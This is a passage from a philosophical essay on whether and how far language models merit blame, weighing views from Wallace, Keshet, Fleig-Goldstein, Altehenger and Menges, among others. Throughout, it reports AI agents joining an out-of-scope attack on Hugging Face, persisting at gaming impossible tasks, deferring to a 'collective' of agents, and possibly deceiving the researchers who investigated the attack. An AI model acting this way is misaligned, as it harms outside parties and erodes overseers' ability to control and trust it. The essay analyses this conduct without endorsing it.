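The agent must also see itself as a fair target for other people's reactions. A model's apology is weak evidence of this. Fleig-Goldstein observes that models often use "You're right", "That's a great new point" and an apology interchangeably, even after a mistake that plainly calls for an apology. Researchers also have no reliable way to read a model's beliefs about itself. timfduffy wants people to argue to models that they are moral agents, and to include such arguments in their training data. If that worked, models would presumably say that they were fair targets, and a sceptic would answer that they had only learned to say so. But the belief's origin in training can't be enough to disqualify it, because Fischer and Ravizza think that children acquire the same belief through moral education. Nobody can yet say whether models meet this condition, so nobody can say whether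 they pass on Fischer and Ravizza's view as a whole.

Wallace's minimum requires the power to grasp moral reasons and to govern oneself by them. The attack doesn't prove that the agents lacked this power, because someone who sees a decisive reason against an act and does it anyway is the standard case of a person who deserves blame. To exempt the agents, one would have to show that they couldn't have held back for that reason. The refusal suggests that at least one could, although the agents ran on several models, and another model might have lacked the power.

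Some of the agents also took risks for one another, running experiments that might make them fail their own tasks to gain information for the group. Mother Jones describes one agent that wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and was then apparently persuaded to make the sacrifice. A gang member who would go to prison for his friends but robs strangers isn't exempt from blame. His loyalty shows that he understands what people can owe one another, which makes his treatment of strangers worse. The agents' sacrifices would show the same understanding only if they gave weight to the other agents, rather than to the information the group would gain, and we can't tell from their messages whether they did. Wallace sets the highest minimum, and the evidence about whether the agents meet it is the weakest.

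### Above, beside or below a child

Unlike the spam filter and the delivery robot, a frontier model probably scores above zero for flexibility, norm representation and reason sensitivity. It therefore deserves some blame on a view where blame rises from zero, even if every capacity is necessary for blame. Whether it deserves more or less than a child depends on how one combines the scores. The scores in this table are invented.

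| | Flexibility | Norm representation | Reason sensitivity | Average | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-year-old | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.216 | 0.6 |
| Language model | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.216 | 0.4 |

Averaging the capacity scores puts the model slightly above the child, multiplying them puts the two level, and taking the lowest puts the model well below. So "about as responsible as an eight-year-old" has no clear meaning until someone defends a way of combining the scores.

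Fleig-Goldstein gives a deeper reason to doubt the comparison. He thinks that systems, like people, can be committed to a norm more or less strongly, and that one commitment is stronger than another if it breaks down under only some of the conditions that break the other. A vegan who eats meat only when starving is more strongly committed than one who also eats it when refusing would be rude. But if one vegan eats meat only when there is nothing else on the menu, and another only to avoid awkwardness, neither is more strongly committed, because neither set of conditions includes the other.

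The same holds for honesty. Suppose a child lies only when she is afraid of punishment, and a model misinforms people only when a conversation gets very long or a user invents an authority. These conditions don't overlap, so neither commitment to honesty is stronger. Two models can be easier to compare. When a user insisted that 3 + 3 was 7, GPT-3 would often agree and apologise, while GPT-4 kept to 6. If GPT-4 also held firm wherever GPT-3 did, it had the stronger commitment to getting sums right.

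Fleig-Goldstein calls the commitments of language models genuine but limited, and "alien" to ours. If he is right, a graded view should place models on a different scale from children. That makes it hard to treat models as people treat a child such as Jane. People blame her less than an adult and teach her more, because they know roughly what an eight-year-old finds difficult and expect her to outgrow those difficulties.

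### Does a model choose what it writes?

Some philosophers think that no score would be high enough. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that responsibility requires commitments that an agent can recognise as its own and keep, defend or disown. Someone who lies to you has committed himself to a course of action, but someone who hurts you during an epileptic seizure hasn't.

Such commitments require mental states that mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a much colder room is malfunctioning, but it can't be mistaken, because the number has meaning only for people. Keshet puts language models in the same class as thermometers. At each step, a model calculates how probable each possible next token is and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different replies, and Keshet warns against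 interpreting this variation as choice.

Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but the probabilities may depend on reasons. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of agreeing to write a reference for a job applicant, but a 5% chance once the user mentions that the applicant invented his degree. Only the draw from these probabilities is random, so the model would still respond to the invented degree if its developers made it always take the most probable token. His argument therefore has to rest on meaning and ownership, and sampling adds little to it.

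He argues that nothing has meaning for a model because its training rewards predicting human text and never uses the model's own output. That is true only of the first stage. Later training scores the model's own replies, so a reply can have consequences for the model that produced it. This doesn't prove that anything matters to the model, but it makes the comparison with a thermometer less apt.

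Keshet's answer to functionalists is also too quick. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, and he replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't give a system states that are meaningful to it. But functionalists also care about the internal processes that connect inputs to outputs. Saying that statistics govern a model's replies doesn't settle much either, since neurons govern ours and we still act for reasons.

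His best example is a model that says in one conversation that people should keep their promises and in another justifies breaking them. People contradict themselves too, but a friend who remembers both remarks can make them withdraw one or explain the contradiction. Nothing that took part in the model's first conversation is present in the second to withdraw or explain what was said.

Fleig-Goldstein's test for commitment is whether a system keeps pursuing a goal as well as it can when its own limits change. This test avoids the question of meaning. He accepts that a smart toaster would be slightly committed to making toast if it fetched bread when it had none and ordered more when the bread bin was empty. He adds that such a weak commitment doesn't make the toaster responsible for anything.

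Keshet could answer that the test measures persistence, and the July agents' behavior partly supports him. They kept trying to get a passing score when their tasks were impossible, so on this test they were strongly committed to passing. They were much less committed to staying within their tasks. On Fleig-Goldstein's scheme, an agent that breaks a norm may be blameworthy if it is committed enough to that norm, and is merely incompetent if it isn't. He leaves no room for an agent that is competent and beyond reform, although he would still confine such an agent or take away its privileges. His scheme therefore excuses the agents that cared least about the limits of their tasks.

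### Designed histories and missing faces

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue that a robot with every capacity a moral agent needs would still not be responsible, because engineers made it. They draw on Mele's view that an agent's autonomy depends partly on its history. If a company hypnotised a generous man overnight so that he cared only about its profits, most people would hesitate to blame him for his ruthlessness the next day. Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot's history undermines its autonomy from the start. If that stops it from being a moral agent, it can't be even partly responsible, so a graded view of blameworthiness wouldn't make it blameworthy either.

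But the hypnotised man had values of his own, which the company overrode. A model has no earlier self for its developers to override, and in that respect it is more like a child, who also doesn't choose her first values. Developers control the process far more closely than parents do, but they often fail to get what they want. OpenAI didn't set out to build agents that would attack another company, and nobody meant to teach the models trained to write insecure code to misbehave more widely. The traits people would most like to blame a model for are often ones that nobody designed.

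List's comparison with corporations also counts against the view that designed agents can never be responsible. Founders write a company's charter and choose its purpose, yet people still hold the company responsible years later. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that a company's members can change its purpose from within. Today's models differ in this respect, but this is a difference in ability, and List sees no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't do the same.

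Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that machines lack the kind of body that responsibility requires. On their account, something can be responsible only if we can conceive of it feeling remorse and of punishing it, and can imagine feeling remorse ourselves for having blamed it unjustly. We tell remorse from annoyance at the consequences by faces, voices and movements, and machines have none of the right kind. If somebody said that a thing that looked like a filing cabinet felt remorse, it isn't clear what would make the claim true or false. Sparrow and Flenady admit that this account is controversial.

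People can also recognise remorse from conduct. If a woman who cheated you writes to confess a second fraud that you would never have discovered, her letter is good evidence of remorse even if you have never seen her face. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that the letter is evidence only because you already know what sort of creature writes letters. That reply is hard to refute, but it makes the objection depend less on what a particular system can do than on what kind of thing it is.

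Sparrow and Flenady also argue that machines can't assert anything. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they hold that asserting something means committing oneself to back it up with reasons and actions. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but doesn't grab her favourite toy and flee doesn't really mean it. They add that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured but can't stop at a red light. Agents with tools have narrowed this gap, since they can act on what they write. But Sparrow and Flenady start from the premise that machines can't be responsible and conclude that machines can't assert anything, so their argument gives no independent reason to accept the premise.

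Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, accepts a similar link between speaking and responsibility but reasons in the other direction. Suppose an assistant tells you that a film starts at eight, but that is the start time in Hong Kong. Somebody seems to owe you an apology, and only the assistant told you anything. Löhr concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or people need a broader notion of responsibility, and he prefers the broader notion. Because he proposes changing what "responsible" covers, his argument does little to show that a chatbot merits resentment as people now understand it.

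### The conversation or the stored model?

The argument about promises raised the question of what one would be blaming. A post on an online forum, *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, points out that anything able to give reasons could once also answer for what it did, so nobody had to ask whether something could have one ability without the other. One commenter thinks language models can give reasons but can't answer for what they do, partly because a model has no ongoing existence as a single coherent thing. There are at least two candidates for the thing being blamed.

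| | A single conversation | The stored model |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | The model at work on one text | The parameters, kept on a company's servers |
| Effect of a complaint at the time | Can change the next reply | None |
| Effect of later training | None, because the conversation is over | Can change replies to everyone |
| Does it matter whether the complaint is sound? | Yes, to some extent | Only if whoever scores the replies takes it into account |

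A conversation has whatever norm representation and reason sensitivity the model has, because it runs on the model's parameters, but its flexibility lasts only until the conversation ends. The stored model can change much more widely and permanently, but those changes depend on how training scores its replies. So neither has all three capacities in the way a child does, who hears why kicking is wrong and is a little less likely to kick the next day.

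Whether the agent is a single conversation or the trained model matters most for forward-looking views. Jefferson counts someone as a responsible agent if holding her responsible can develop or maintain her moral agency. Rebuking a conversation might do that for a few minutes, whereas training can improve a model for years without anyone having held it responsible. Saving notes from one conversation for the next would reduce the gap. But the next conversation could follow a note saying "check the Sunday timetable" without having done anything wrong, just as a new employee can follow a note left by a predecessor. Views that consider only how an agent came to act have less difficulty, since they can treat the parameters and the text together as the mechanism that produced the reply.

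timfduffy leans towards holding the particular instance responsible, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation. He compares blaming one instance for another's act to blaming him for what a version of himself did in a parallel branch of the universe. He would accept the blame if the branches were very similar. That seems too generous to the blamer. If a version of you that split off this morning robbed a bank, it might be alarming to learn what you are capable of, but you still wouldn't have robbed a bank.

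The inquiry into the July attack shows how the stored model and the instance attract different kinds of blame. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the hacking and then helped to investigate it. Other instances had attacked Hugging Face, so it would have been strange for the researchers to resent the one sorting their transcripts. But it was reasonable for them to worry that it might deceive them, and they wrote that they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied. It makes sense to distrust the stored model, and probably also to disapprove of its character in the way Altehenger and colleagues defend, because its dispositions carry over from one conversation to another. Resentment for an act makes sense, if it ever does, only towards the instance that did it.

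### Rare harmful replies

A model that almost always responds well to reasons will still sometimes produce something harmful, and it is not obvious that it deserves blame each time. Sripada calls the same difficulty about people the fallibility paradox. In his example, Fei repeats a fairly demanding psychological task many times and is deeply committed to doing her best. The processes that produce her responses are so reliable that she counts as responsive to reasons on every trial, but because she is human, she will inevitably make rare errors. Theories that base responsibility on responsiveness to reasons seem to imply that she is morally responsible for these errors, which Sripada thinks is wrong.

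The paradox is sharper for models because they write so many replies. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, a model that writes 10 million replies produces about 1,000 harmful ones. A clerk with the same failure rate who answers 40 letters a day, 250 days a year, writes about one harmful reply a year, and most people would forgive it.

Sripada considers whether different mechanisms might be at work when Fei is right and when she is wrong, which would let the theory excuse her errors. The theory may not be able to excuse a language model's errors this way. If the same prompt produces a harmless reply 9,999 times and a harmful one once, all the replies come from the same parameters and the same probabilities, and only the random draw differs.

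The same average rate could also arise if one prompt in 10,000 always led to a harmful reply and the rest never did. Developers can tell the two cases apart by running the prompt that produced the harmful reply another 100 times, which nobody can do with a moment of Fei's life. If the harmful reply almost never comes back, it was a slip like hers, and blame seems out of place. If it comes back every time, the model has a blind spot, like a man who is considerate to everyone except waiters. People do blame such a man, so a model with a blind spot is a better candidate for blame than one that slips, provided a model is a fit target for blame at all. The attack on Hugging Face was not a rare slip, since more than half of the agents that had found one another took part.

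Fleig-Goldstein would sort failures by their causes. Suppose a driver misses a change in the speed limit. If another car was overtaking him dangerously, he has an excuse. If he was upset about work, he deserves a ticket but can keep his licence. If he was drunk, and this keeps happening, he should lose his licence. Fleig-Goldstein thinks the dividing line depends mostly on what an agent can improve. Limits that an agent can't reasonably overcome by its own efforts excuse it, so Fei's errors are excused. An inability to improve enough shows that the agent isn't competent.

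These two tests conflict when applied to a deployed model. Because its parameters stay fixed, it can't train away faults that persist across conversations, which seems both to excuse each failure and to count against its competence. Fleig-Goldstein's remarks on reliability suggest that the answer depends on the model's job. A pocket calculator that gets one sum in a hundred wrong is useless, while people might accept the same error rate from an assistant that drafts letters. But this helps us decide when to stop relying on a model, not whether to blame it, since a calculator that we throw away for being unreliable hasn't done anything to deserve blame.

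## What should we do differently if blame comes in degrees?

Suppose a language model merits a fifth of the blame that a capable adult would merit for the same act. The main reason to reproach it more mildly than the adult probably doesn't apply, because people go easy on one another mainly because harsh words hurt, and there is little reason to think they hurt a language model. Tone matters more for its effect on what the model does next. Some models abandon right answers when a user merely expresses doubt, so an angry message that gives no reason may make a model give in without finding its mistake.

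Partial blame could instead include more explanation. Jefferson recommends this for Jane, and it also suits a system that responds to reasons unevenly. If a model books you a table at a restaurant that closed last year, saying "You've ruined my evening" gives it little information about its mistake. "You relied on a review from 2019 and didn't check whether the place was still open" identifies the fault. An engineer could type the same words while debugging, so they amount to blame only if the user also holds the failure against the model.

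Partial blame could also mean using only some forms of blame, each at full strength. A user might rebuke a model, stop trusting it and disapprove of its character, as Altehenger and two colleagues allow, without resenting it. This is the easiest version to put into practice, because people can often do without resentment but can't feel a fifth of their usual amount. But there may then be no single scale of blame. If one system merits only rebuke and another only disapproval, neither is clearly more to blame.

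### A fifth to blame, or one chance in five

Someone who says a model is "about a fifth blameworthy" may be certain that it merits a fifth of the full blame. Or she may think there is a 20% chance that it merits full blame and an 80% chance that it merits none. If a fully capable agent would merit 10 units of blame for the act, the model's expected blame is 2 units in both cases, but she should respond differently in each. The table shows how far, on average, each response would be from the merited amount.

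| Response | Certain that it merits 2 | 20% chance that it merits 10, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No blame | 2 | 2 |
| A mild rebuke (2) | 0 | 3.2 |
| Full blame (10) | 8 | 8 |

The mild rebuke is exactly right if she is certain, but if she is unsure it will be either 8 units too mild or 2 too harsh, and saying nothing does better on average. Someone who thinks large errors are disproportionately bad could square them, and the mild rebuke would then do better, with an average squared error of 16 against 20 for silence. But that treats blame as a way to hedge against uncertainty. If you are 20% sure that your flatmate took money from your desk, you don't give him a fifth of the rebuke he would deserve for taking it. You ask him about it, or keep quiet and count the money next time.

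If blaming something blameless is four times as bad as failing to blame something that merits it, she needs to be more than 80% confident before blaming the model fully. Even that may not be enough if her confidence comes only from group figures. Suppose 95 of every 100 agents on a network joined an attack, a far higher share than in July 2026. It would still seem unfair to resent an agent just for being on the network. Now suppose only half of them joined, but a log that is right nine times out of ten records a particular agent sending the commands. The chance that this agent took part is lower, at 90%, but blaming it seems much more reasonable because the evidence is about that agent in particular.

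The two cases also call for different evidence. If a system is partly sensitive to reasons, she should expect mixed test results, and more tests only make her estimate of its sensitivity more precise. If the question is whether it is a fit target of blame at all, she needs a test that fit and unfit systems would pass at very different rates. Suppose, for illustration, that a fit system passes 80% of the time and an unfit one 10%. If she starts out 20% confident that the system is fit, one pass would raise her confidence to 67% and a second, independent pass to 94%, while a single failure at the start would lower it to 5%.

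Much of the doubt about frontier models is about whether they are fit targets of blame at all. Nobody knows, for example, whether they see themselves as fair targets, and it would be a mistake to report that ignorance as a low degree of blameworthiness. People can also be unsure about the degree. If someone thinks it equally likely that a model merits no blame and that it merits 40% of the full amount, her average is 20%, an amount she is sure the model doesn't merit.

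### Birthdays and partial excuses

Criminal courts separate a defendant's degree of responsibility from their confidence that he is guilty. A jury that thinks he is probably guilty has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to convict him, rather than give him part of a sentence.

Legislators set a fixed age of criminal responsibility, which is 10 in England and Wales and 14 in Germany. The difference doesn't mean that German children learn right from wrong four years later. Children's understanding grows gradually, but courts can check a child's age much more easily than they can measure understanding. We have no equally good stand-in for a machine's understanding. A model's parameters are easy to count, but their number is a poor guide to whether the model can tell a sound complaint from a baseless one.

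Partial excuses let the law recognise some degrees of blame. In the seventeenth century, the English judge Matthew Hale accepted that people could be partly insane but thought this should not excuse any crime. The Scottish lawyer George Mackenzie replied, in effect, that if complete madness brings complete impunity, partial madness should reduce the punishment in proportion. Scottish practice followed Mackenzie. Juries in capital cases could convict but recommend mercy, and in the nineteenth century a judge invited a jury to convict a man called Dingwall of culpable homicide instead of murder because of his state of mind. Many common-law countries now have a defence of diminished responsibility.

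The philosopher David Brink argues in *Fair Opportunity and Responsibility* (2021) that responsibility comes in degrees, so courts that treat everyone as either fully responsible or not responsible at all will punish many impaired people too much. Ideally, the penalty would match each person's responsibility exactly. But judges and juries can't detect small differences in responsibility, and wouldn't know how to respond to them if they could. Brink therefore wants at least one category between full responsibility and none. More categories would match people's responsibility more closely, but a Dutch scheme with five levels didn't work.

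His reasons apply at least as strongly to machines, where the measurements are worse. A rule with three outcomes (no blame, some forms of blame, every form) would be easier for people to apply than a scale from 0 to 1. It would still need two boundaries, but a mistake at either would be less serious than a mistake at a single boundary between no blame and every form of it.

### Reasons to blame something blameless

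Staff who complain about a spam filter that loses job applications may have good reason to blame it, even if it does not deserve blame. Altehenger and Menges argue more generally that if blame aimed at a new kind of target would still do enough of the valuable things it does for people, we have a *pro tanto* reason to extend it to that target, one that other considerations may outweigh. They examine six functions of blame and think that most would survive the change of target.

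| Function | Does it survive with machines? | Does it depend on what the machine can do? |
|---|---|---|
| Retribution | Probably not | Yes, blame would have to harm it |
| Changing behaviour | Yes, if the machine can learn from blame | Yes |
| Conversation about what went wrong | Yes, among people | Only if the machine is to take part |
| Protest | Yes | No |
| Signalling one's values | Yes | No |
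| Managing relationships | Yes | Yes, it must be able to meet or breach expectations |

Altehenger and Menges don't mind giving up retribution, because they don't think harming the guilty is good in itself. They also doubt that blame could harm current systems, which probably have no painful experiences and no desire to avoid blame.

They are more optimistic about changing behaviour, and even think machines have an advantage over people, because a person who has learned a lesson may still give in to temptation, whereas a machine will act on what it has learned. The July agents make this harder to believe, since some of them recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined in anyway.

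Blame can still work partly as conversation. In 2024, Altehenger and Menges doubted that AI systems could take a full part in one, because the systems couldn't explain or justify their decisions, and it was unclear whether they could ask for forgiveness. But people also discuss the crimes of long-dead slaveholders, which helps them recognise similar wrongs now. Protest doesn't have to reach its target either, since people can protest against a dictator who will never hear about it.

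When blame serves as a signal, it is often meant for someone other than the person blamed. If a colleague tells a racist joke and you object, the target of the joke learns that you are on her side. Altehenger and Menges imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first. A diner's loud complaint may not affect the robot, but the customers kept waiting will know that she noticed.

Their account of relationships comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who thinks that to blame someone is to revise your relationship with him because he has fallen short of its standards. Their example is Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. If Stevens became careless about the staff plan, his employer could give the job to somebody else. If a program drew up the plan and began to put bargain hunting first, the employer could respond in much the same way. This still looks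 a little like giving up on a ladder with a broken rung, but the program had priorities and its users expected it to have better ones, which seems enough to make the comparison with Stevens fair.

People usually object that blaming the blameless is unfair because blame hurts. Altehenger and Menges reply that this objection doesn't seem to apply to machines if blame can't hurt them. They say that blaming children can also be permissible because of its good effects, even when they don't fully deserve it. But children can be hurt, so blaming them needs a stronger justification than blaming a machine that can't be hurt. The same would be true of a future system that minded what people thought of it. Such a system might be a better candidate for blame than today's models, but it would also be easier to wrong by blaming it unfairly.

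### Does blaming the machine let the company off?

If people are busy blaming a self-driving car, they may forget to ask who designed it. Altehenger and Menges accept that this worry is valid. They reply that their reason for blaming the car can be outweighed, so sometimes people should blame only the company. In other cases nobody else is at fault, so blaming the car doesn't distract from anyone. And sometimes it is worth responding to the machine even though a person is to blame, because the victim needs support now and the designer isn't there.

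Wasserziehr argues in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that treating AI as a moral agent is a dangerous mistake, because AI is a tool built by people with clear, often corporate, interests. The more we humanise these systems, the more easily their makers can dodge responsibility. Wasserziehr traces the habit of humanising AI to everyday words such as "learning", "hallucinating" and "companions". We have no tradition of calling industrial machines strong, even though they can lift far more than people can.

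The history of a word doesn't settle whether a system has the capacities that matter for blame. But the warning about makers is a serious problem for Altehenger and Menges. Their position requires people to blame a machine while remembering that it may not be at fault, and a company's lawyers would have every reason to persuade them that it is.

A graded view lets a company say that its model was partly responsible, but this doesn't reduce the company's own blame, because blaming one party doesn't leave less blame for the others. Suppose two nurses each fail to check a patient's allergies, and either check would have saved him. The second nurse's carelessness doesn't halve the first nurse's blame. Similarly, if a model merits a fifth of the full blame for leaking medical records, that doesn't reduce its developer's blame to four-fifths. The developer's blame depends on what its staff knew,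 what they tested and which warnings they ignored. If they couldn't have foreseen the leak, that excuses them, but it would excuse them just as much if the model merited no blame.

Compensation is different because it is a fixed sum. Altehenger and Menges report List's suggestion that an AI system's responsibility could be backed by assets, financial guarantees or insurance, so that the system or its legal representatives could pay fines and compensation. If a victim is owed £100,000 and the system's fund pays £20,000, the company owes £20,000 less. That is fine if the company paid for the fund and remains liable for the rest. If its liability ends when the fund runs out, it has bought cheap protection, and Wasserziehr's worry is justified.

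### How people share out the blame

Experiments on whether people blame machines less than they blame humans have had mixed results. Kneer and Stuart's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* describes one in which participants found self-driving cars less blameworthy than human drivers for hitting a pedestrian, although almost half still blamed the autopilot. In other studies, people blamed the machine more than a human who did the same thing.

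Kneer and Stuart tested whether blame depends on what a machine can understand. They told 347 Americans about Jarvis, a robot that manages potato fields for a farming company. Jarvis uses a new fertiliser although it is aware of a 20% chance that this will pollute the groundwater. In the simplest version, Jarvis has concepts such as potato and dollar but not pollution or human health. A more advanced Jarvis also has those concepts, can hold a conversation and forms hypotheses about what people think and feel. The most advanced also has something like emotions. Each participant read about one version, in which people either fell ill or didn't, and rated from 1 to 7 how much blame Jarvis and the company deserved.

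Participants blamed the simplest Jarvis much less than the other two. The robot's abilities accounted for about 13% of the variation in blame, but adding something like emotions made no significant difference. This looks more like a threshold than a steady rise, though three versions are too few to be sure. Kneer and Stuart place the threshold at the ability to understand other minds, but their middle version also gained language and the concepts of pollution and health, so any of these could explain the increase.

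They also conclude that people shift blame from the company to a more sophisticated robot, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference in the company's blame fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.055) and accounted for under 2% of the variation. Participants thought it was clearly less wrong to put a more sophisticated robot in charge, but that may be a sensible judgement about the company's choice. A farm that puts a robot with no understanding of pollution in charge of its fields is more careless than one that picks a robot that understands it.

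*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes a better test of who gets the blame. In its first experiment, 260 people read about a hospital's AI system that wrongly gave low priority to a patient, who died. In one version a nurse had to approve each decision, in another she stepped in only when necessary, and in the third the system ran without human control. Participants rated the responsibility of the nurse, the hospital board, the system and the IT staff who designed it. Ratings of the three human parties were very similar across the two versions where the nurse had some control, but differed greatly from those in the version where she had none. The system's rating was effectively the same in all three.

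If people divided a fixed amount of blame, one might expect the machine's share to change when the humans' shares did. The result doesn't rule out a fixed total, because the changes among the humans could have cancelled each other out. A second experiment, with 520 people, varied whether the system followed the reasons its users would have found decisive, and whether its behaviour could be traced to someone who understood it. This affected the ratings of the IT staff and the board but not those of the system or the nurse. The effects were small, accounting for about 2% and 3% of the variation, but they suggest that people can hold designers responsible for poor design without changing their view of the machine.

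### Scoring machines for responsibility

Regulators may want something more systematic than the public's reactions. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, proposes a Responsibility Index based on a system's complexity, autonomy and predictability. The index extends a four-level scale by the philosopher James Moor. The first level covers things that merely affect people for good or ill, such as a watch that helps its owner be punctual. The second covers machines with ethical limits built in, such as a cash machine that won't pay out more than the balance. The third covers machines that reason about ethics, and the fourth covers full moral agents like adult humans. Czyszczoń wants lawmakers to use the three factors alongside the risk categories in the European Union's AI Act.

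All three factors vary by degree, so the scheme is graded, but none of them measures what matters in the theories of blame, such as whether a system represents norms or tells a sound complaint from a baseless one. Predictability is an especially poor guide to blameworthiness. A slot machine is unpredictable but merits no blame, and a scrupulously honest woman will predictably hand in a wallet she finds because she responds so well to reasons.

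The factors make more sense as a measure of how hard it will be to trace a harm back to a person. Czyszczoń is mainly concerned with such responsibility gaps, which arise when a learning system does something that nobody clearly has to answer for. A high score would then be a reason to require more of the people who build and deploy the system, such as stricter testing, better records and enough insurance to cover the harm it could do.
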